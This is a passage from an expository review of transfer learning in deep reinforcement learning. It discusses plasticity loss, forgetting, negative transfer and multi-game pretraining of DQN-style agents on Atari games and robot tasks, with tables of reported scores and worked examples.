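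Rainbow did about equally well with ReLU and CReLU units when trained from scratch on single games for 100 million frames, so CReLU did not simply make it a better learner. CReLU also prevented the decline without a larger network. Both agents received the same sequence of rewards, but only the one with ReLU units lost its ability to learn, so the changing rewards alone cannot explain the loss.

### When plasticity loss begins

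A score can stop rising for reasons other than plasticity loss, such as poor exploration. Nikishin and colleagues designed a test that separates the two. Partway through training, they freeze the last two layers of a double DQN, h_old, and add two copies of a new set of layers with identical random weights. Only one copy, h_new, continues to learn:

Q(x) = h_old(x) + h_new(x) − h_copy(x)

The two new parts cancel at first, so the agent's Q-values and behaviour are the same as before. The number of trainable weights also stays the same. If the agent then improves faster than an untouched copy, the old layers had probably lost plasticity. Nikishin and colleagues ran this test on 57 Atari games with three seeds, adding the new layers after 25, 50 or 100 million frames. Four games illustrate the range of results:

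| Game | Effect of the new layers | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | The score leaves a plateau and roughly doubles | Plasticity loss from about 25 million frames |
| Space Invaders | Faster improvement late in training | Plasticity loss from about 100 million frames |
| Assault | The score stays on its plateau | Too little exploration |
| Robotank | No benefit | No sign of plasticity loss |

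In Assault, the agent has to start using a previously irrelevant action at around 2,800 points, and fresh weights did not help it discover that it needed to.

Farebrother and colleagues stopped their source training at 50 million frames, probably before plasticity loss had begun in Space Invaders, which is consistent with the gains they found in that game. Plasticity loss can begin sooner in other games, as it did in Phoenix, but the DQN kept improving on default HERO, which is evidence against plasticity loss there.

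The same test would be useful when fine-tuning on a new reward, because it restores trainable weights but leaves the old Q-values in place. If a warm-started agent then learned as fast as one trained from scratch, plasticity loss would be the likely cause of its earlier slowness. If it still learned slowly, the old Q-values or features would be more plausible causes.

### Remedies and unresolved causes

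Nikishin and colleagues found that new layers helped more when the agent used a higher learning rate or made more updates per step, and less when the network was larger. These settings seem to affect how much plasticity a network loses, but the findings don't establish the mechanism.

Inactive units are unlikely to be the only cause of lost plasticity. *AltNet* (2025) describes the precise cause as unknown and divides the remedies into regularization and resets, which give all or part of the network new random weights. One reset method keeps several networks and resets them one at a time, so the others can keep playing.

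*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) offers a more specific theory. In this theory, every update in effect begins a slightly new task because the training targets in reinforcement learning keep moving. The theory identifies two causal mechanisms, a loss of rank (roughly the number of independent ways in which a network's features can vary) and a loss of gradient. The paper also proposes a remedy, Sample Weight Decay, that can be added to existing algorithms.

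Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, still consider the causal mechanisms of plasticity loss unclear. They found that in PPO agents that draw continuous actions from a bell curve, the width of the curve significantly affects plasticity loss. A DQN has no such curve, but the result suggests that exploration and plasticity may be harder to separate than they appear.

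Remedies for plasticity loss also don't transfer reliably between algorithms. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) tested a range of them on agents that learn only from their current policy's experience. Several didn't help, and some were worse than no remedy. Methods they call "regenerative" worked consistently in small grid worlds and in games such as Montezuma's Revenge.

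#### Negative transfer that the remedies did not cure

*Reset & Distill* (Ahn, Hyeon et al., 2024) provides strong evidence that plasticity loss does not explain all negative transfer. Its experiments used simulated robot-arm tasks and two actor-critic methods, SAC and PPO. After 3 million steps, agents trained from scratch could almost always push an object around a wall. Agents that had first learned to sweep an object into a hole failed completely at the wall task, but then did much better on a third task, closing a window.

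If the network had generally lost its ability to learn, the third task should have suffered too. The usual indicators of plasticity loss were also mixed, since many units were inactive but the weights were still changing a good deal. With each of four remedies, including CReLU and a method that resets inactive units, success at wall-pushing remained far below the level reached by training from scratch.

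Ahn and colleagues then ran 780 experiments with pairs of tasks. The harm depended on the first task, the second task and the agent's algorithm. In a later version of the study, *Prevalence of Negative Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they add that recent methods for increasing positive transfer did not solve the problem either.

A network still tied to the old reward would explain this dependence on the earlier task better than plasticity loss does. But the tasks also differ in their objects and in the movements they require, and the experiments do not separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the reward. The researchers avoid negative transfer by learning each new task with freshly initialised networks, then training a second network to imitate the result. This gives up the warm start, so it does not show what causes the negative transfer.

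### Short and long source training

The length of the source training offers another way to look for plasticity loss. Halvagal and colleagues, whose DQNs mostly gained a little after 10 million steps on the source game, ran the same transfers with PPO. Each agent trained on the target for 20 million steps, and the scores average three seeds:

| Source → target | DQN, from scratch | DQN, warm start | PPO, from scratch | PPO, warm start |
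|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong → Breakout | 4.15 | 4.90 | 5.13 | 4.73 |
| Space Invaders → Breakout | 4.15 | 5.45 | 5.13 | 5.06 |
| Breakout → Pong | 11.78 | 12.69 | 2.12 | −1.67 |
| Space Invaders → Pong | 11.78 | 5.89 | 2.12 | −2.05 |
| Breakout → Space Invaders | 19.27 | 19.29 | 15.72 | 15.17 |
| Pong → Space Invaders | 19.27 | 20.17 | 15.72 | 16.82 |

PPO improved in only one pairing, although most of its losses were small compared with the variation between runs. Halvagal and colleagues connect the difference between DQN and PPO to what each method learns. In their labyrinth experiments, DQN features grouped places that were equivalent with respect to the goal, while PPO features grouped places that called for the same action. They expected DQN's grouping to transfer better to another game with a similar symmetry.

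They suggest the same explanation for the DQN's negative transfer from Space Invaders to Pong. Space Invaders looks roughly the same when flipped left to right, and Pong when flipped top to bottom. But Breakout has the same symmetry as Space Invaders, and a DQN trained first on Breakout did slightly better in Pong than one trained from scratch, so the direction of the symmetry can't be the whole explanation.

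The neutral or negative transfer after 200 million source steps comes from a single seed, so it is weaker evidence than the short runs. Plasticity loss is a reasonable guess at the cause, since the games and their rewards were the same after short and long training. However, longer training could also tie the features more closely to the source game's reward or visuals. Halvagal and colleagues did not reset units, add fresh layers or retrain the long-trained networks on their own games, any of which would have helped isolate plasticity loss.

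### Forgetting a skill before it is needed

CReLU preserved Rainbow's ability to learn, but the agent still had to relearn each game every time it returned to it. Forgetting is therefore a separate problem from plasticity loss. It can matter even when only performance on the new game counts, because that game may require old skills.

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, divide a game into situations close to the start and situations that the agent reaches only later. Early in fine-tuning, the agent sees almost only the situations close to the start. Training on them changes weights that the agent also relies on in later situations, so its skills there can decay before it gets to practise them.

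A Q-value that depends on two features shows how training on one part of a game can cause forgetting in another. Suppose both features are 1 near the start, only the second is 1 later on, and each has a weight of 0.5. An action's Q-value is then 1.0 near the start and 0.5 later. In the new game, the correct values are 0.4 and 0.5. If the agent trains only near the start, both weights fall equally to 0.2. This corrects the early Q-value but lowers the later one to 0.2, when it should still be 0.5. If a competing action there is worth 0.3, the agent will choose wrongly. Had it trained on both situations, it could have reached weights of −0.1 and 0.5, which give the correct value in each.

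Wołczyk and colleagues tested this with actor-critic agents in three environments. NetHack is a dungeon game with a new layout in every run. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves through rooms full of traps, and rewards are rare. The third environment is a robot task with four stages: hammering in a nail, pushing an object, pulling out a peg, and pushing an object around a wall.

| Environment | Skill before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the best retention method |
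|---|---|---|---|
| NetHack | Imitates an expert program and scores about 5,000 | The score falls and does not recover | Over 10,000 points |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Can play from Room 7 onwards | Success in Room 7 drops and only partly recovers | Faster learning and a higher score |
| Four-stage robot task | Can do the last two stages | No better than training from scratch | Completes all four stages 80% of the time |

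In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent needed about 20 million steps to reach Room 7. By then it had lost much of its skill in that room, and agents that had retained their skill began to outperform it. In the robot task, success at pushing the object around the wall had fallen to zero after 100,000 steps of fine-tuning. The agent later relearned this stage, but with a different policy.

#### How the agents retained their skills

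The most effective methods penalised the agent for departing from its old policy. Behavioural cloning applies the penalty to stored situations from the first training:

penalty = average over stored states s of KL( π_old(s) ‖ π_new(s) )

KL divergence measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ. The KL penalty lets the agent learn new behaviour near the start of the game while it keeps rehearsing the later parts. It worked best in Montezuma's Revenge and the robot task.

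Kickstarting applies the same kind of penalty to the states the agent currently visits. It worked best in NetHack, where the old policy was reasonable from the start. It failed in the other two environments because the old policy had never learned the early stages, and the penalty made the agent copy its poor behaviour there. Keeping old experiences in the replay buffer also helped in the robot task. A DQN could do this without changing its learning rule.

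If the agent is forgetting, preserving its old behaviour should help, and the losses should be largest in situations it doesn't meet early on. Both predictions held here. If the old skill were instead tied to a reward that no longer applied, preserving the old behaviour should not help and might do harm. NetHack is an especially clear case because the agent had learned by imitation, without any reward, but its performance still deteriorated during ordinary fine-tuning.

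The retention penalty holds the agent back when the old policy is poor. Some forgetting in NetHack was reasonable in the short run. The expert solves box-pushing puzzles that earn nothing immediately but unlock useful equipment, and the fine-tuned agent gave them up for quicker rewards.

Forgetting may have contributed to the early drop in Breakout that Farebrother and colleagues found. If their agent began fine-tuning with mostly random moves, it would often have missed the ball and had little practice with partly cleared walls. Forgetting is a less plausible explanation for HERO, where the levels the source agent had practised most no longer appear.

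Forgetting could also mislead an experimenter who compares an agent given a new reward with one that keeps the old reward. The agent with the old reward soon returns to the places it knows and keeps practising there, while the agent with the new reward may go elsewhere first. Only the agent with the new reward would then lose skills it needs later, and its slow learning would look like a lasting influence of the old reward. Testing both agents regularly from many saved positions would show whether the agent with the new reward was losing those skills.

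### Q-values that describe the old policy

A Q-value that is accurate for one policy can be misleading for a better one. Suppose a robot can choose a safe grip worth 0.6 or a faster grip worth 0.9 if a precise follow-up movement succeeds and 0 if it fails. The old policy completes that movement half the time, so the faster grip is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the safe grip looks better. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time would make the faster grip worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The old Q-values therefore rank the grips in the wrong order for the improved policy, even though the reward is the same.

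Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, studied how much this matters in practice. Their agents had a policy separate from the Q-function, the network that assigns Q-values to actions. They could therefore give every agent the same pretrained policy and vary only the Q-function's initial weights, which were either pretrained on recorded demonstrations or random.

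The six tasks included lifting a block, fitting a tool onto a peg and solving a light puzzle with a robot arm. Each task's reward was the same before and during fine-tuning. Pretraining the Q-function brought little or no improvement, and on several tasks it slowed learning. Any early advantage disappeared with further training. Repeating the experiment with 20 updates per step, and with a second algorithm, did not change the conclusion.

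To find out why, Dong and colleagues compared the old policy's actions with those of agents that solved the task almost perfectly, and measured how often each Q-function preferred the expert's action. Even when they first trained the old policy to nearly 100% success, its Q-function had somewhat different preferences from the one produced by online training. The two were still fairly similar, so the pretrained values had some use, but the agent had to correct them through new experience. Three methods for improving the Q-function using only the recorded data did not close the gap.

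If Q-functions are tied to the reward, these should have helped, because the reward had not changed. The mismatch with the old policy may explain why the benefit was small. Another possible explanation is that all the agents started with a useful policy, which immediately supplied good experience, so even a random Q-function could learn quickly.

Narrow data may have added to the problem. A single policy tends to choose similar actions in the same situation, and a Q-function trained on its behaviour gave nearly the same value to different actions. Dong and colleagues therefore trained several policies on the same kind of data and filled the replay buffer with experience from all of them. Performance after fine-tuning was on average 26% higher than with ordinary Q-function pretraining. Using more policies generally helped even when the total amount of experience stayed the same.

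This mismatch should affect a plain DQN less when the game is unchanged. The DQN's training targets use the highest Q-value on the next screen, so it learns the values of its own best play rather than those of a separate policy that imitates demonstrations. This fits the quick recovery in Matic's self-transfer check on Pong.

A new reward usually changes the best policy too, so the two explanations are hard to separate. A maze experiment could change only the best policy by keeping the goal in place and blocking the usual route to it. If a warm-started DQN took as long to find the new route as to find a new goal that required an equally large detour, there would be little reason to attribute the delay to the change in reward in particular.

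## Pretraining on many games

Most of the networks described so far were small and learned a single game before the transfer. Their failures could come from Q-learning itself, which trains a network towards its own predictions, or from pretraining a small network on only one game. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations by training one network on many games, or on many variants of one game, before fine-tuning it.

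### Imitating several DQNs

An early attempt avoided Q-learning in the first stage. Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Actor-Mimic Deep Multitask and Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network to copy the choices of several expert DQNs, each of which had learned a different Atari game. They first turned each expert's Q-values into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σₐ′ exp Q(s, a′)

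If an expert's Q-values for two actions are 1.0 and 0.5, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38. Q-values of 11.0 and 10.5 give the same probabilities, so the copying network doesn't have to reproduce the level of each game's Q-values. Its training targets are also fixed, because they come from experts that have finished learning.

Parisotto and colleagues also tried ordinary Q-learning on eight games at once. That network played a few games reasonably well, such as Boxing and Enduro, but made little or no progress on others, including Breakout and Pong. Giving each game its own later layers hardly helped. A network of the same size trained to imitate experts averaged at least 78% of the expert's score on five of the eight games.

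For the transfer experiments, the researchers trained a larger network to imitate experts in 13 games, then removed its output layer and trained the rest as an ordinary DQN on seven other games. They limited the imitation stage to 4 million frames per game because longer training hurt transfer. A second version of the network was also trained to predict the experts' internal features. The area ratios below are calculated from the scores that Parisotto and colleagues report after every million frames.

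| Target | From scratch, 10M | Choices copied, 10M | Choices and features copied, 10M | Area ratio, choices | Area ratio, choices and features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 258.7 | 311.3 | 225.5 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| Gopher | 1,539 | 1,142 | 982 | −0.14 | −0.21 |
| Krull | 6,005 | 7,835 | 6,923 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Road Runner | 31,647 | 31,416 | 23,342 | 0.04 | −0.15 |
| Robotank | 34.0 | 23.0 | 23.3 | −0.30 | −0.19 |
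| Star Gunner | 45,322 | 53,642 | 56,839 | 0.79 | 2.17 |
| Video Pinball | 11,893 | 123,337 | 26,379 | 8.59 | 1.34 |

Pretraining saved millions of frames on Breakout, Star Gunner and Video Pinball. In Star Gunner, the network that had copied both choices and features scored 18,111 after 3 million frames, while a DQN trained from scratch needed 8 million to reach 16,017. Parisotto and colleagues suggest that Breakout and Video Pinball benefited from Pong, one of the source games, in which the player also keeps a ball in play with a paddle.

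Robotank is a case of negative transfer. It was the only first-person 3D game in the experiment, so Parisotto and colleagues suspect that the source games provided no useful knowledge. That would explain why the pretrained network did no better than the DQN trained from scratch, but it did worse, so something in the old weights must have hindered its learning. Old Q-values can't have been the cause, because the network had never learned any. Gopher's ratios are also negative, but its scores are so erratic that the difference may be due to chance.

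The scoring in Krull can hide the effect of pretraining. The player is supposed to complete a series of minigames, but one of them, crossing a spider's web, gives very high scores for quick, mostly random jumping. Every DQN, pretrained or not, learned to die on purpose in the first minigame, run to the web and jump in a corner until the spider caught it. This is a local optimum, where any small change to the policy lowers the score even though a very different policy might do better. Good features do little to help an agent stuck there, so Krull is a poor test of whether they transferred.

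### Offline Q-learning on 40 games

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales and Generalizes*, used Q-learning for the first stage as well. Their network learned offline, meaning only from recordings. The recordings came from DQNs learning 40 Atari games, with up to 50 million steps per game.

An offline agent may overestimate an action that rarely appears in the recordings, and it can't discover the mistake by trying the action. Kumar and colleagues therefore used conservative Q-learning, which adds a penalty to the usual loss:

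penalty = α [ log Σₐ′ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here a is the recorded action and α is a small weight, usually 0.05. With only two actions, both with a Q-value of 1, the expression in brackets is 0.69. If the unrecorded action's Q-value drops to 0, the expression falls to 0.31, so the penalty favours recorded actions.

Three further changes allowed the method to work with networks of up to 80 million parameters:

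- **Architecture:** They used ResNets, deep networks from image recognition, and added a learned map that helps preserve the positions of objects on the screen.
- **Categorical values:** For each action, the network assigns probabilities to 51 possible amounts of future reward. The Q-value is their average.
- **Feature normalization:** The network rescales its last shared features so that their squares always add up to 1.

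Each game had its own head, but the games shared all other layers. The table gives median scores for the largest network with and without individual parts of the method, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%.

| Part removed | Games | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative penalty | 40 | 11.1% | 98.9% |
| Learned position map | 40 | 54.9% | 98.9% |
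| Categorical values | 40 | 59.5% | 98.9% |
| Feature normalization | 6 | 80.4% | 98.0% |

Categorical values may help because Q-values have different ranges in different games, even with clipped rewards. If the correct Q-value is 10 in one game and 0.1 in another, a 10% error produces a squared error of 1 in the first and 0.0001 in the second, so the first game dominates training. With categories, the training signal at each output is the difference between two probabilities, which can't exceed 1. This may not be the whole explanation, because Kumar and colleagues had already tried to even out the reward scales in the version with squared errors.

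They also left open whether the benefit came from using categories or from predicting the whole spread of possible rewards. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) tested categories without predicting that spread, by keeping a single number as the training target and dividing it among nearby categories. For a target of 0.594 and categories at 0 and 1, the simplest version assigns probabilities of 0.406 and 0.594, which give an average of 0.594. The researchers' preferred version spreads the target over about six categories. When large networks learned many Atari games or variants together, it performed 1.8 to 2.1 times as well as training with squared errors. Categories therefore seem to help on their own. The researchers attribute most of the benefit to better handling of noisy and changing targets, which a DQN also faces during fine-tuning.

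#### Fine-tuning on three unseen variants

Kumar and colleagues then moved the pretrained network to three of the variants from the 2018 study: Freeway m1d0, which has heavier and faster traffic; HERO m1d0, which starts on level 5; and Breakout m12d0, which has hidden bricks. The 40 source games included the default versions of all three. They kept the convolutional weights, gave all later layers random weights, and let the agent play each variant for 3 million frames.

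This agent clearly outperformed both an identical network trained from scratch for 3 million frames and the plain DQN from the 2018 study, which had trained on each variant for 50 million frames. That DQN had averaged 4.8 crossings in Freeway, 1,425 points in HERO and 67.6 points in Breakout. The HERO result is notable because a plain DQN with a warm start had done worse there than one trained from scratch. However, the results come from a single pretrained network, with two fine-tuning runs per variant. Kumar and colleagues did not test HERO m2d0, where the evidence for negative transfer was strongest.

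The plain DQN used about 16 times as much data from each variant, but this comparison leaves out the pretraining. The large network had already learned from at least 10 million recorded steps, or 40 million frames, of the default version of each game. The DQN was also a weak baseline in Freeway, where its average probably depended on one lucky run. The same large network trained from scratch is a fairer comparison, though 3 million frames may be too few for such a large network to learn much without pretraining. A longer run could show whether it would catch up with the pretrained network.

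#### Network size, variety or Q-learning?

Network size alone can't explain the advantage, since the from-scratch network was just as large. But a single network may have needed to be large to learn 40 games.

It is less clear how much the variety of games contributed. Kumar and colleagues did not pretrain the same large network on a single game, so the gain in Freeway could have come almost entirely from recordings of Freeway. Positive transfer between variants evidently does not require other games, because Rusu and colleagues achieved it in most cases after training on just one default game.

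To test how much Q-learning contributed, Kumar and colleagues compared their network with a masked autoencoder, which learned from the same games by filling in hidden parts of the screen, without rewards or actions. The autoencoder did poorly on the three variants. In a summary of the work, *Pre-training generalist agents using offline reinforcement learning*, Kumar and Levine (2023) take this as a sign that Q-learning had taught the network something about how the games behave, beyond what they look like. This is plausible, but the autoencoder also had a different architecture and its weights stayed frozen, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective. Learning from rewards may also help only on familiar games, since Kim and colleagues found an advantage on new modes of those games but not on new games.

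The successful agent used Q-learning both before and after the transfer, so Q-learning doesn't always produce a bad starting point. None of the three variants has a new reward, so the experiment didn't test how the agent would cope with one.

### When larger networks transferred worse

An earlier study had suggested that Q-learning was the problem. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) pretrained networks on recordings of 41 Atari games and fine-tuned them on five others (Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders and Star Gunner), using only 1% of the available recordings for each new game. With conservative Q-learning, larger networks did not consistently transfer better, and the scores of the largest ones dropped sharply. Even so, Q-learning with pretraining outperformed Q-learning from scratch.

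Their decision transformer did best. It works much like a language model but continues recordings of games instead of text. It uses the last few screens to predict how much reward will follow and which action comes next. During play, it first picks a high but plausible amount of future reward, then an action consistent with that amount. Its training targets come from the recordings and never from its own predictions. Lee and colleagues concluded that Q-learning becomes less stable as networks grow.

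Kumar and colleagues argue that the network architecture was the more likely cause. Lee and colleagues had used a convolutional network first developed for the actor-critic method IMPALA, and their reward-conditioned approach also got worse as that network grew. With ResNets, Q-learning on the source games improved as the network grew, with either a squared-error or a categorical loss. After fine-tuning on the same five new games, the pretrained ResNet scored 45% higher on average than an identical network without pretraining. Each study pretrained its networks with only one seed, but together their results make it unlikely that Q-learning alone caused the earlier decline.

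These gains on new games came from fine-tuning on recordings. When Kumar and colleagues let agents play an unseen game, Space Invaders, none of the pretrained networks worked well. They suspect that the agents had not learned to explore, which isn't necessary when learning from recordings. But rewards are easy to find in Space Invaders, so the random later layers may have mattered more. These layers make the agent play badly at first, so it has to learn from its own bad play, whereas the recordings include much better play.

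### Many variants of one game

Taiga, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Multi-Task Pretraining and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of variety more directly. They pretrained an IMPALA agent on several variants of one Atari game, then fine-tuned it on variants it had never seen. When they increased the number of source variants without increasing the total amount of training data, the agent generalised better, even though it had less practice on each source variant.

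The advantage of pretraining on more variants could still be present after 200 million frames of fine-tuning. A head start in score would normally fade over such a long run, so the pretraining may have produced better features, as Taiga and colleagues suggest. They also found that larger networks became critical as the number of source variants grew. A small network may therefore be unable to benefit from all the variants it is trained on.

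This is better evidence for variety than the 40-game study, but it doesn't settle the question for DQNs because IMPALA is an actor-critic method. Comparing many source variants with few also doesn't test for negative transfer, because an agent pretrained on many variants could outperform one pretrained on few and still learn more slowly than an agent trained from scratch.

Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues used a similar setup, with 63 variants of Asteroids and 29 of Space Invaders, for part of their comparison of classification with squared-error regression. They studied how well one network could learn many variants at once, so the gains from classification don't measure how quickly the network would learn a new one.

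### Pretraining on unrelated games

Transfer to entirely new games has been much less successful when agents must collect their own experience. Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, pretrained Rainbow agents on up to ten Atari games for 1 million steps. They then fine-tuned the agents for 100,000 steps on each of five others: Pong, Assault, Battle Zone, Ms. Pac-Man and Beam Rider. Across ten seeds, agents trained from scratch were competitive with the pretrained ones.

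Mandi and colleagues also tried keeping only the convolutional layers and giving the later ones random weights. On average this made little difference, so the later layers were probably not the main obstacle. The researchers suspect that Atari games have too little in common, but they acknowledge that ten source games may be too few. The Rainbow agents may also have learned poor features because their pretraining was short. They took only 1 million steps in all, while Kumar and colleagues trained their largest network with 10 million updates, each on 512 recorded steps.

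Pretraining on more games can also hurt performance when the pretraining uses no rewards. *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes networks that learned visual features from recorded play, without using the score, and then kept those features frozen while an agent learned each game. In its experiments, learning features from eight Atari games together led to worse performance in three of them than learning from one game at a time. Q-values and rewards played no part in learning those features, so they can't have caused the interference.

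Interference between games also affects more complex agents. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) reports that UniZero, an agent that plans with a learned model of its game, performed much worse when one network had to learn several Atari games. The paper introduces a modified version, ScaleZero, and compares it on sets of 8 and 26 games with separate UniZero agents trained on one game each. The comparison therefore concerns learning games together rather than relearning after a transfer.

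Pretraining worked much better in the other two environments that Mandi and colleagues tested. In Coinrun, a platform game with computer-generated levels, they trained PPO agents on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels and fine-tuned them on 20 new ones. The pretrained agents had a clear advantage over agents trained from scratch, and pretraining on more levels helped. The plain DQN in HERO had much narrower training, since it saw only the mazes it could reach from the start of the default game. Training on many HERO-like mazes would test whether this narrow training was why it failed on later levels.

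The other environment was a simulated robot arm, controlled by an agent that uses Q-values to decide where to move. The agent learned ten tasks from five demonstrations each, then had to learn an eleventh without demonstrations. Mandi and colleagues tested five new tasks this way, and the pretrained agent learned all five significantly better than an agent trained from scratch. Before any practice on the new task, it pushed a button in 63% of attempts and picked up a cup in 36%, but it almost never succeeded at the other three tasks.

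Each task here rewarded a different outcome, so the reward changed as well as the objects. What the agent had learned from its Q-values was therefore useful for a new goal, at least when the same arm had practised ten other goals. But rewards were rare in these tasks, which gives a pretrained agent an extra advantage, as it did in the busier versions of Freeway.
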